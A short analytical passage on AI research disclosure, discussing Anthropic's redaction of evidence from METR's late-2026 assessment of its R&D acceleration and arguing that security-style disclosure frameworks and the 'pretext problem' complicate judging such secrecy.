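Anthropic used a related argument in November 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed how quickly the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

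Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors, who may have no intention of harming anyone. This could still be a safety concern if faster competition leaves less time to make powerful systems safe. But that would be a structural risk, which Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out of their framework. A company can't use their questions about attackers and defences to decide how much to reveal about its methods for doing research faster.

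A company would also want to keep such methods secret for commercial reasons, so Crootof's "pretext problem" is especially difficult here. METR saw the evidence and could publish its own conclusion, which partly addresses the problem because readers do not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's description. But they still can't examine most of the strongest evidence or judge how much of it would have helped a competitor.
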